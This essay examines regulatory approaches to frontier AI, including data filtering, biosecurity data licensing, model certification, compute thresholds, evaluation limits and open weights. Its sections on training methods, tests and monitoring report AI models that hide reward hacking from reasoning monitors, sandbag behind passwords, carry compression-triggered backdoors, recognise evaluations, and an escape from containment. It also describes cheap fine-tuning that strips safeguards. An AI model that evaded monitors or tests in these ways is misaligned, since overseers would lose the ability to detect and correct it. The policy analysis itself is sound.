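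Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attack of ten thousand steps would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone gave them. O'Brien and colleagues found that the models did well when given a passage containing the answer to a question. They reply that a person who can find the passage could read it, which is fair for a single fact but less so for a plan that combines hundreds of papers.

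In Anthropic's experiment, filtering had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models with and without filtering and tested them on multiple-choice questions about weapons, on which guessing would score 25%. Filtering lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%. The researchers call this a 33% reduction because the model's lead over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Even the unfiltered model scored not far above chance, so the result is weak evidence about what filtering would do to a frontier model.

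Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. For their largest model, filtering tokens meant that reaching a given skill at predicting medical text took about 7,000 times as much computing as it would have without a filter. Removing whole documents increased the computing needed only about 30-fold. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for frontier models, but those are vastly larger than the models tested. By the usual estimate, training one of the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, less than a four-thousandth of 10^26. Larger models may also learn more from each dangerous document that a filter misses.

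A newer method would make the certificate harder to write. In *DETER* (2026), researchers filtered out medical text and then used some of it in training to push the model away from learning medicine. They tested this only on models with up to about a billion weights. If it works on larger models, a certificate that required training data to contain no dangerous documents would disqualify models made safer this way.

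#### Models trained on genes and proteins

Filtering training data matters most for specialized biology models, because their developers usually release the weights. Evo 2's developers, for example, trained it on DNA but left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether fine-tuning could undo that exclusion. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on some virus species and evaluated it on a related species they had held back. After less than one hour of fine-tuning on a single H100, it predicted the held-back species' genetic sequences about as well as harmless ones from its original training. When they held back a whole genus, a broader group, much longer fine-tuning helped only a little in one of two cases and made no significant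 difference in the other.

Maiwald and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins. The filtered models did worse on viruses and almost as well on everything else, and the largest model lost the most performance. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for under $80 of computing, even in the largest model. That figure excludes the cost of finding the data, but most of the data is public.

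Given these results, a dataset certificate could be good evidence about a model only while the model stays on the developer's own computers. Once someone publishes or steals the weights, anyone with the missing data can restore the knowledge for less than the price of a textbook. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the models or the data may be necessary.

### Licensing access to dangerous data

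Controlling data would mean licensing the people who use a few dangerous datasets, instead of certifying all the data a developer has gathered. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels.

| Level | Typical data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
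| 2 | How animal viruses cross between species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Users with verified identities and hardware keys |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist immunity and drugs | Approval of the use, and work in a secure environment |
| 4 | Virus variants with these traits enhanced beyond known natural strains | Screening in advance, and further monitoring |

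At the top two levels, scientists would bring their code to the data. They would work on isolated computers, and reviewers would check the results before anything left. If someone trained a model there on the most hazardous material, its weights would have to stay too.

Congress would create a Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. A scientist would classify a project before collecting any data, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover companies as well as universities with federal grants. Bloomfield and colleagues want the deadlines and appeals because committees at the National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and their refusals are difficult or impossible to appeal.

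Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on dangerous biological data, though not this scheme. Jassi Pannu, one of the scheme's designers, told Axios that developers currently have to guess which data to leave out because no expert guidance exists.

The fine-tuning experiments give the idea some support. Filtering some virus families out of the protein models' data had little effect on their performance on other families, so an attacker would probably need data on the family of interest. But restricting data on a single species would achieve little, since Evo 2 could learn about that species from related ones. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at the nonprofit NTI, considers it an open question how broad the controls need to be. Bloomfield and colleagues also concede that they would have to revise the levels if models can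 learn dangerous skills from genetic sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels protect.

The largest gap is that the rules would apply only to new data, so virus sequences already on thousands of computers would stay there. The scheme could still matter, because the most dangerous data may come from experiments nobody has run yet.

It could also slow the response to an epidemic, a worry raised in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but someone has to decide when one has begun. Scientists published the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on January 11, 2020, and the World Health Organization declared an emergency 19 days later. An exemption that depended on such a declaration would have come too late for the first work on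 vaccines.

EBRC (2026), a consortium of biological engineers, has urged the federal government to replace the current mix of access requirements with a single data-use agreement. This would make any set of levels easier to administer. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar levels for the models.

### Disclosure laws in California and Europe

California and the EU already regulate training data, but neither requires a developer to get its general training data approved. California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. A company that offers generative AI to the public there must post a high-level summary of its training data covering twelve topics listed in the law, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary on an official template and to adopt a policy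 for complying with copyright law. Regulators can penalize a company that fails to publish a summary, but a company that accurately describes a dangerous dataset complies with these disclosure rules.

Even this much disclosure has led to a lawsuit from xAI. The company argues that the California law takes its trade secrets and forces it to speak, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Lawfare argues that the outcome may depend on how strictly the court tests the law against the First Amendment, and that the standard it chooses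 could affect other AI transparency laws.

A dataset certificate would require far more detail than California does, but the developer could give it to an examiner in confidence. Confidentiality would probably weaken the complaint about forced speech, but the complaint about trade secrets would remain because the agency could leak them.

### What counts as an algorithm

People use "algorithm" to mean at least three things: a method for training a model, the architecture of a neural network, and a rule that turns information about a case into a decision.

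Some decision rules are short enough for an examiner to read. For example, a standard formula for estimating kidney function from a blood test used to multiply the result by about 1.16 for Black patients, which could make their disease look milder. Specialists recommended dropping the multiplier in 2021. An examiner could have found it by reading one line of the formula.

A training method or an architecture reveals much less. The same code could train the triage assistant on data with or without kidney patients, and only the version trained with them would suggest safe doses. GPT-2 and the protein models in the filtering experiments are all transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A certificate for the transformer would cover most modern AI without distinguishing safe models from dangerous ones.

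Rules about a particular training method could still be useful. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried to stop a model from cheating on programming tasks by penalizing it whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so people monitoring its reasoning could no longer catch it. A regulator could restrict penalties of this kind without certifying training methods in general.

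#### Tutt's "FDA for algorithms"

The best-known proposal to license algorithms is *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), by the lawyer Andrew Tutt. He argued for a federal agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration because complex algorithms, like drugs, can have serious effects that even experts struggle to predict or explain.

Tutt's agency would classify algorithms by how predictable they are, how easily people can explain them and how much harm they could do. It could set standards for performance, design and liability, and require disclosure. For the most dangerous uses, it could keep an algorithm off the market until its maker had shown in trials that it was safe and effective. Tutt wanted one national agency because he thought courts, states and regulators for separate industries would produce a patchwork of rules, and few of them would have enough expertise.

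Tutt mainly used "algorithm" to mean a trained system in a product, such as the software that drives a car. A trial makes sense for such a system because testers can observe what it does. Nobody can test a training method this way without first using it to train something. In current terms, his proposal is closer to certifying models and their uses than to certifying the code that produces the models.

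### Controlling more efficient methods

Governments might also want to license training methods because better methods let developers train equally capable models with fewer chips, which weakens controls on chips and facilities. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a run that needs 32,000 chips today would need about 150 in three years, even if chips did not improve. A government that could slow the spread of better methods would have more time before small groups could train today's most dangerous models.

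*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explores whether the government could classify AI research as it classified nuclear research. It also describes an earlier precedent. Around 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard led a campaign among scientists to withhold research that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. One withheld report showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

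But Szilard's group was small, and it was lucky that the Germans made a mistake. Secrecy usually delays a discovery only until someone else makes it. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ secretly invented public-key cryptography, which now protects most online payments. Within a few years, American academics independently invented it and published it.

The ideas are also hard to list. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. Their model beat one four times its size that had taken about the same amount of computing to train. Other developers drew a rule of thumb from this, which was to use about 20 tokens of text for each weight. An agency that wanted to control that advance would have to license an idea that can be stated in one sentence. Many other gains come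 from combining small changes to the code and the data, and an engineer may not know which changes matter until after a long series of experiments.

Review would also require every developer to show its most valuable methods to the same office, which would become an obvious target for spies. Officials who left for jobs in the industry would know the methods of their new employers' rivals. It seems more practical to require companies to guard these methods as a condition of a facility or developer license. Companies already want to keep their methods from competitors, and the government would not need a list of forbidden ideas.

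### Whether code is speech

A requirement to get a license before publishing an algorithm would also have to comply with the First Amendment. The main precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a license to export it, which could include posting it online.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled that the export licensing requirement was a prior restraint, meaning that he needed official permission before he could speak. The panel found that the rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too few safeguards, such as firm deadlines and court review. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government loosened its export rules before the rehearing.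 Because the ruling was withdrawn, it doesn't bind later courts, although lawyers still cite it.

Decisions by two other appeals courts do count as precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court applied a more lenient test because the order targeted what the program did.

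Mark and Scher conclude from these cases that the First Amendment "likely protects model algorithms, but not weights". Engineers write, read, discuss and teach training code in languages such as Python, but nobody discusses a trillion weights one by one. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the Ninth Circuit panel did not protect. They think a commercial algorithm may get less protection than Bernstein's academic work.

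Mark and Scher discuss the counterargument that a language model's function is to produce language, so a court may be unable to separate what the weights do from what they express. Another counterargument is that people communicate by publishing weights. Researchers download them to check one another's results and to study how models work, and a scientific dataset can be worth publishing even if nobody reads it number by number. *Corley* also makes it harder to argue that a file loses all protection because it is written for a machine. No court ruling that Mark and Scher cite decides the question for weights. The export category for model weights that the Commerce Department dropped in November 2026 covered only unpublished weights, so it would not have tested the question directly.

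Even if the First Amendment applies, Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a requirement for approval before a model's release if the procedure has adequate safeguards. They think classifying research would be much harder to defend. Courts presume that a direct ban on publishing is unconstitutional unless the government can show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. A license to run a large training job should be easier to defend than a license to publish a paper about training, because the first regulates what a company does with its computers.

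The government has met that standard for research at least once. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had worked out the design largely from public sources. Six months later a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case.

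## Certifying models

Most of the AI bills in Congress would have someone examine finished models. The most detailed plan for this is *Certified Safe* (2024), which Cole Salvador wrote as a Harvard undergraduate. It adapts the FAA's type certification of aircraft and proposes a Federal AI Administration to run the process.

### Salvador's approval process

| Phase | What the developer submits | What the agency decides |
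|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The number of operations it plans to use in training | Whether the project exceeds 10^26 operations and needs a certificate |
| Before training | The design and data, a schedule, forecasts of the model's abilities, and safety and security plans | Whether to authorize training |
| Training | Test results from unfinished versions, and a plan for the final tests | Whether training may continue, and what the finished model must satisfy |
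| Compliance | Test results and arguments for each requirement | Whether the model meets all of them |
| After release | Incident reports, notice of changes and new test results | Whether to keep, suspend or revoke the certificate |

The decision to authorize training depends heavily on forecasts. Developers can use their planned computing and data to estimate how accurately a model will predict text. Salvador would have them convert this estimate into expected test scores, with margins of error, for a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Suppose a developer forecasts 40 to 50 points on a hacking test at the halfway checkpoint, and the model scores 70. The developer would have to revise its later forecasts, and the agency could demand stronger security or pause the run. A developer that forecasts too high would pay for security the model doesn't need.

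While the model trains, the agency would write the certification basis, a list of requirements for release, and the developer would write a plan of tests to show that the model meets each one. Salvador wants the requirements to be as concrete as possible and cites the FAA's rule that an airplane's emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual models would face extra requirements. For example, if a checkpoint could browse the web by itself, the agency might require the model to obey the instructions that websites post for automated visitors.

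Planning the tests during training saves time, but it weakens the protection the FAA gets from settling its criteria before the evidence comes in. An AI developer would already have checkpoint results and could propose tests it expected its model to pass. Salvador's agency would have a partial defense in the private tests it built up over the years.

After training, the developer runs the agreed tests and tries to bring out the model's worst behavior. The agency gets full access to the weights and repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without saying in advance which ones. If the model misses a requirement, the developer can retrain it and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a narrower certificate, such as one that allows only the developer's own staff to use the model.

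A model that passes gets a deployment card, which states where and how the developer may offer it and which safeguards must stay on. Any other deployment is illegal. From then on, the developer must retest the model as people find new ways to get more out of it, report incidents, admit inspectors and tell the agency when it plans further training to fix a problem. Salvador's agency examines the model rather than the products that other companies build on it, so nobody at this stage would test the doses that the startup's triage assistant suggests.

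### Five obstacles, and a deeper doubt

Salvador reviews thirteen possible difficulties and calls five of them "deep", meaning that approval could not succeed without much more work:

1. A developer could deploy a model without approval, either secretly inside the company or in place of the model that the agency certified.
2. Nobody knows how to write a list of requirements that covers every serious danger.
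3. Tests may be too unreliable to show that a model meets each requirement.
4. A fixed computing threshold becomes a worse filter as training gets more efficient.
5. Reviews could slow American developers enough to cost the country its lead.

The last problem looks worse now than in 2024. Salvador expected each developer to produce a new generation of models every one to two years. He also hoped reviews would speed up with practice, as they did at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where the median review of a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But Anthropic alone released several models in 2026. At that pace, even a three-month review might take up most of a model's time at the frontier.

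Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, raised more basic doubts in their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?* Drug approval works partly because a drug is a fixed molecule at a stated dose. A model is much harder to define as a product because developers keep updating it and other companies combine it with their own tools. Several companies may therefore contribute to a harm even though the regulator has examined only one of them.

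Carpenter and Ezell also think that the risks of AI are too poorly understood for approval regulation. A drug company can give a drug to thousands of patients, compare them with a control group and count the heart attacks. Nobody can estimate the frequency of an AI catastrophe that way, because none has happened. Approval regulation, in a phrase that Salvador quotes, belongs to "the world of large samples and well-defined risks". It can be precise. The FAA's rule for commercial space launches, for example, caps expected casualties at 0.0001 per launch. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that regulators may assume that the worst harm so far is the worst possible.

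Another difference is that a bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, while a model can also harm people who never used it. Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval altogether, but they want governments to learn from lighter forms of regulation and improve the tests first.

Their doubts are a strong objection to a certificate that declares a model safe in general, but a weaker one to a narrow finding, such as that a model gives novices little help with biological weapons. An examiner can test for that much as a drug company tests a drug, by letting one group of volunteers use the model and another use only the internet. OpenAI ran a trial of this kind in 2024 with 100 participants and found at most a mild advantage from GPT-4. The trial was small, but a regulator could ask for a larger one with the same design.

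### When to examine a model

An examiner has the most evidence just before release, when the model is finished and the developer has settled on its safeguards. The MONITOR Act would require a license at that point. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that requiring a license only for release may be inadequate. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

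Someone can steal or leak a model before its release. Developers also let paid testers and their own employees use it well before customers do. Some models may never go on sale, because the developer plans to use them to invent something and sell the invention. A license for development could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues compare such a license to the special certificate that experimental aircraft need even for research flights. They would reserve licensing for the most dangerous AI work, and they worry that early rules could become hard to change before regulators understand the technology.

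The theft in the invented case happens before release, which supports their argument. Testing the model earlier would not have stopped the thief either, because testing doesn't protect the file. A security requirement that took effect before training began might have helped. Such a requirement is a condition on the facility and the company, even if a law calls it part of the model's license.

Before training, an agency can approve only a plan, because there is no model to test. Once the model exists, a first examination is most useful before the company starts using it internally. That point is hard to define because engineers run unfinished models all the time, and a model may use tools during reinforcement learning. The OpenAI model that escaped containment in September 2026 was still in training, so a check before internal use would have come too late.

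A regulator could define internal deployment as the first time a model gets access to the company's real code, systems or research instead of a test environment. The draft SAFE AI Act would need such a definition, since it calls for tests before internal deployment. A full review at that point would delay the developer's own research every time it built a better model. A few days of mostly automated tests for specified dangers, such as hacking, would delay it much less, and the broader review could wait until release.

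### Which changes make a new model

A certificate has to identify the model it covers. A hash can show whether two sets of weights are identical, but it is a poor guide to whether they behave alike. Changing one weight in a trillion changes the hash, though the model will almost certainly behave the same. A model can also become much more capable when it is given more time to reason, even though its hash stays the same.

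Fine-tuning is the most common change. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Developers rarely publish how much computing the original took, so modifiers often don't know it and use a third of a fixed threshold instead. For a model in the EU's top risk category, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

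Very few modifiers will reach that threshold. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, by the usual rule of thumb. If the startup fine-tunes a model with 200 billion weights on 50 million tokens of medical text, it uses 6 × 200 billion × 50 million = 6 × 10^19 operations. It would need to do about 55,000 times as much training to become a provider under the guidelines.

The EU rule is a reasonable way to decide who is responsible for a very large modification, but a small one can also change a model's behavior drastically. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Salvador would require a developer that fine-tunes a model during the review to repeat a large, representative sample of the tests, however little computing the fine-tuning took. This is safer, but expensive for a company that updates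 its model every week.

#### Distilled and compressed models

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Anderljung and colleagues describe how Stanford researchers spent less than $600 in 2023 to fine-tune Meta's LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model. The result, Alpaca, fell short of the model it imitated. Two years later DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had much more success when it trained several small models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. Some of these models did very well at math.

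A distilled model has different weights from the original and may lack its safeguards, so it needs its own examination. But distillation can use too little computing to reach any practical threshold. To close this gap, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted a distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek probably spent far less than that to distill its small models.

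Compression usually means rounding each weight, for example from 16 bits to 4. A model with a trillion weights then takes up half a terabyte instead of two. The compressed copy normally behaves much like the original, but in 2024 Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich built models that behaved harmlessly at full precision and maliciously after standard compression. A developer should therefore have to rerun some of the tests on the version that customers will use.

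#### Several models behind one interface

A chatbot may use several models to answer questions and others to screen the questions or answers. Certifying each model separately would not show how the combination behaves. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a component called a router sent easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a model that reasoned for longer. An adjustment to such a router could send dangerous questions to the model least able to refuse them.

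The same arrangement makes cheating easier. Salvador worries about model substitution, in which a company gets one model certified and deploys another. Outsiders would struggle to detect this from the answers alone, because the same model can answer a question differently each time. An inspector with access to the company's servers could compare the hash of the running model with the hash on the certificate. The certificate would also have to list the router, the filters and the other models in the system.

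#### More time to reason

A model uses about two operations per weight for each token it writes. A model with 200 billion weights therefore uses about 4 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it first reasons for a million tokens, it uses about a thousand times as many operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that models trained to reason this way reliably do better on many tasks when given more time.

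Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a working cyberattack on each independent try, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one in 100 tries. An examiner who allows only one try would record a failure 99% of the time. The certificate should therefore state how much reasoning and how many attempts the examiner allowed, and the developer should need approval to sell much more of either.

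#### Models that keep learning

Some models could adjust their weights after release by learning from their users. A certificate for a fixed set of weights would then be out of date after the first update. The regulator could ban such learning, as aviation regulators do for now, or approve an update procedure in advance, as the FDA does for some medical devices. The procedure would limit what the model may learn from and include tests it must keep passing. Advance approval works best when the developer knows what the model is supposed to learn, which is seldom true of a general-purpose assistant.

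A practical certificate would list the exact weights, the surrounding filters and tools, the maximum reasoning time, and the kinds of changes the developer can make without new approval. The amount of retesting required after any other change should depend on how much the change could alter the model's behavior, rather than on how much computing it used.

### Computing thresholds

A law also needs a trigger for these examinations, and most proposals use training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that this measure is attractive because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and greater capability can mean greater risk. A developer can also calculate the figure before training, and an inspector can check it against invoices. The EU applies extra rules to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would apply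 above 10^26. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 33 trillion tokens would take 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the bill's threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan show that this number is ambiguous. Developers train models partly on synthetic data generated by other models, and lawmakers have to decide whether to count the computing that produced it. Training runs also fail and restart from an earlier checkpoint, which raises the same question about the lost computing. Suppose the successful parts of a run take 9.2 × 10^25 operations, the synthetic data took 5 × 10^24, and the developer lost another 5 × 10^24 to crashes. The model is under the threshold if only the successful training counts, and over it, at 1.02 × 10^26, if everything counts. A developer near the threshold would have a strong incentive to count only the successful training.

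Some of their questions are harder. If a model above the threshold invents a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a second model below the threshold, should the second model count? Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that legislators would have to answer such questions precisely while training methods keep changing, and that different states might choose different answers. They don't claim that the questions are unanswerable.

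Their more serious objection is that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason before answering. The much smaller o1-mini could beat many frontier models at math and coding, although its training almost certainly took less than the threshold of 10^26 operations. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects. But in 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the most powerful models to pass 10^26 within a few years, so the threshold would eventually cover too many models instead of too few.

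Anthropic's figures from December 2026 suggest that a threshold of 10^26 operations still covers too few models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The count includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish reported on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to that post points out that, since Kaplan wrote only "most", the company's strongest models may have used more. Even so, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fallen outside both Salvador's process and the Hawley–Blumenthal tests.

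#### Moving the threshold

Congress could lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, but the regulator would then have many more models to examine. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. These ranges may be too high, since Kaplan also says that public estimates of the computing used for Claude models have typically been too high.

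Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), the think tank CNAS estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $140 million. If the estimate holds, a developer could match that model for about $140,000 five years later. Raising or lowering the threshold would cause the same problems as in checks on data-center customers, so Salvador suggests several tiers, with the lowest requiring only a report.

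Another option is a relative threshold. Kumar and Manning considered one that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing used in the largest run so far. They expected it to capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. The regulator could plan its staffing around that number, but a model would drop out of coverage merely because someone else had trained a bigger one.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a different measure, pretraining loss. During pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. If it typically gives the correct token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and its loss is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. A lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki would have developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and pass each limit only once they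 can understand and monitor their models well enough.

Loss would capture improvements in data and methods that a count of operations misses. But it measures the model before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. It therefore misses what reasoning models gain at that stage, the same problem Ball and Ramakrishnan found with training compute. Kaplan supports shared measures but argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to manipulate and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

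A regulator could require a report on every model above a low computing threshold, then use a short test of dangerous abilities to decide which models need a full examination. The June 2026 executive order already uses a test of cyber skill as its trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base the trigger on a feature of the company, such as its research spending.

### What a passed test proves

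A pass shows that particular examiners, using particular methods, found no problem. If a model passes all of 10,000 independent tests, an examiner can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. At 10 million conversations a day, that could still mean 3,000 daily failures. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble what users will do, and users have often surprised developers. For example, Anderljung and colleagues cite the discovery that language models solve more problems when users ask them to think step by step.

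Tests of ability are more informative when the model succeeds. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the skill, may not have been given the right instructions, or may have had the skill hidden by its developer. Volkswagen put software in 11 million cars that reduced their emissions during laboratory tests, and Salvador warns that a developer could similarly train a model to act less capable until someone enters a password. In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues found that a little fine-tuning often restored skills hidden this way, which is a good reason to give examiners the weights as well as a chat window.

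Another problem with tests of behavior is that a model may recognize them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's tests of whether a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 would misbehave. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in such a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results reveal little about how it will act with real customers.

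The figure does not show that the model changed its behavior. A model can also consider that it is being tested without being convinced of it, and one that also suspected this during ordinary work would have no special reason to behave better in tests. An examiner would need to know how often the model suspects a test in real use. There is some evidence that this suspicion can affect behavior. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals linked to it in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved more in some tests.

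Examiners can make their tests more realistic, for instance by copying real tasks with the private details removed. They can also repeat Anthropic's experiment if they have access to the weights. Neither method can guarantee that the model behaves in the test as it would in real use, so a regulator should rely partly on surveillance after release.

That surveillance has its own limits. Developers typically have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The AI Security Institute reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The regulator should therefore certify a model only if monitors can follow what it does, and should be able to suspend the certificate if they no longer can.

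### Open weights

Suspension works only while the developer controls the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and they can't recall the copies people download or force users to install a fix, keep the filters on or report an accident. Most of the continuing duties in Salvador's plan would have no effect on those copies.

Limiting downloads to approved people is a weak substitute. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, as Anderljung and colleagues recount.

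Open weights also let businesses use models cheaply and let academics study large models that they could never afford to train. Anderljung and colleagues call publication an important public good, but suggest holding back the most capable models until developers can show that release is safe. They compare this to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has had time to fix it.

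An examiner of open weights should test what the model can do after an attacker has modified it. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company fine-tuned the larger model to be as good as they could make it at biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "high" risk level in both areas. A regulator could require the same test, with its own staff or contractors as the attackers.

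The result would still cover only the attacks known at the time. A closed model's developer can respond to a new attack by changing the safeguards, but published weights have to withstand every technique anyone invents later. The standard for publishing weights should therefore be stricter than for selling access to the same model. A regulator could also require a waiting period before publication, so that problems can appear while the developer can still withdraw the model.

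Waiting has a drawback if other countries don't do the same. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI introduced o1, and an American license would not have stopped it. Once a comparable model is available from abroad, refusing to let an American company publish its own prevents little harm. A refusal would prevent the most harm when the model is much more capable than any that people can already download.

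## Approving deployment contexts

To approve a deployment context, an examiner judges whether a system is good enough for a specific use. The applicant states what the system is for, who will use it, in what setting and within what limits. Certifying a model, by contrast, leaves the products built on it unexamined.

In the invented case, the startup might write that its triage assistant ranks adults in hospital emergency departments by urgency and suggests starting doses of 20 common drugs to trained nurses. The examiner could check every part of that statement. "Adults" includes adults with kidney failure, so the startup would have to test the assistant on them or exclude them. If it excluded them, the examiner could ask how the assistant recognizes these patients and whether it declines to suggest a dose. The certificate would cover only this system for this use, so a clinic that wanted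 the assistant for children would have to wait for another certificate.

### Intended use at the FDA

The FDA approves drugs for particular uses. In 1998 it approved Pfizer's sildenafil for erectile dysfunction, under the name Viagra. To sell the same drug for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, Pfizer had to run new trials and apply again. The FDA approved that use in 2005, at a different dose and under the name Revatio. The agency also approves the wording of the label, which lists the drug's uses, doses, known side effects and the patients who should not take it.

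For devices, the intended use also determines whether the FDA has authority. A wristband that counts heartbeats during exercise is generally a wellness product, but it becomes a medical device if the company sells it to detect a heart-rhythm disorder. The FDA judges intended use mostly by the company's claims, though it can consider other evidence. It takes the same approach to AI. The agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to a passage quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

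Since 2016, federal law has excluded some software from the definition of a medical device if it advises clinicians and they can independently review the basis for its advice. The triage assistant would probably still count as a device, because a nurse in a busy emergency department has little time to check its reasoning.

The FDA's review of a drug covers the factory that makes it. An application describes the ingredients, manufacturing process and quality tests, and the FDA can refuse approval if the factory's controls are inadequate, even if the drug did well in trials. In 2008 doctors linked dozens of American deaths to contaminated heparin, a blood thinner. The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant that made the active ingredient, because it had confused the plant with another with a similar name.

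The triage assistant's closest equivalent to an ingredient supplier is the developer of the underlying model, and the startup cannot give inspectors access to that company. Drug companies have a similar problem with suppliers that keep their methods secret from customers. Such a supplier can send the details to the FDA in a confidential master file, which customers can then refer to in their applications.

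### How AI devices reach the market

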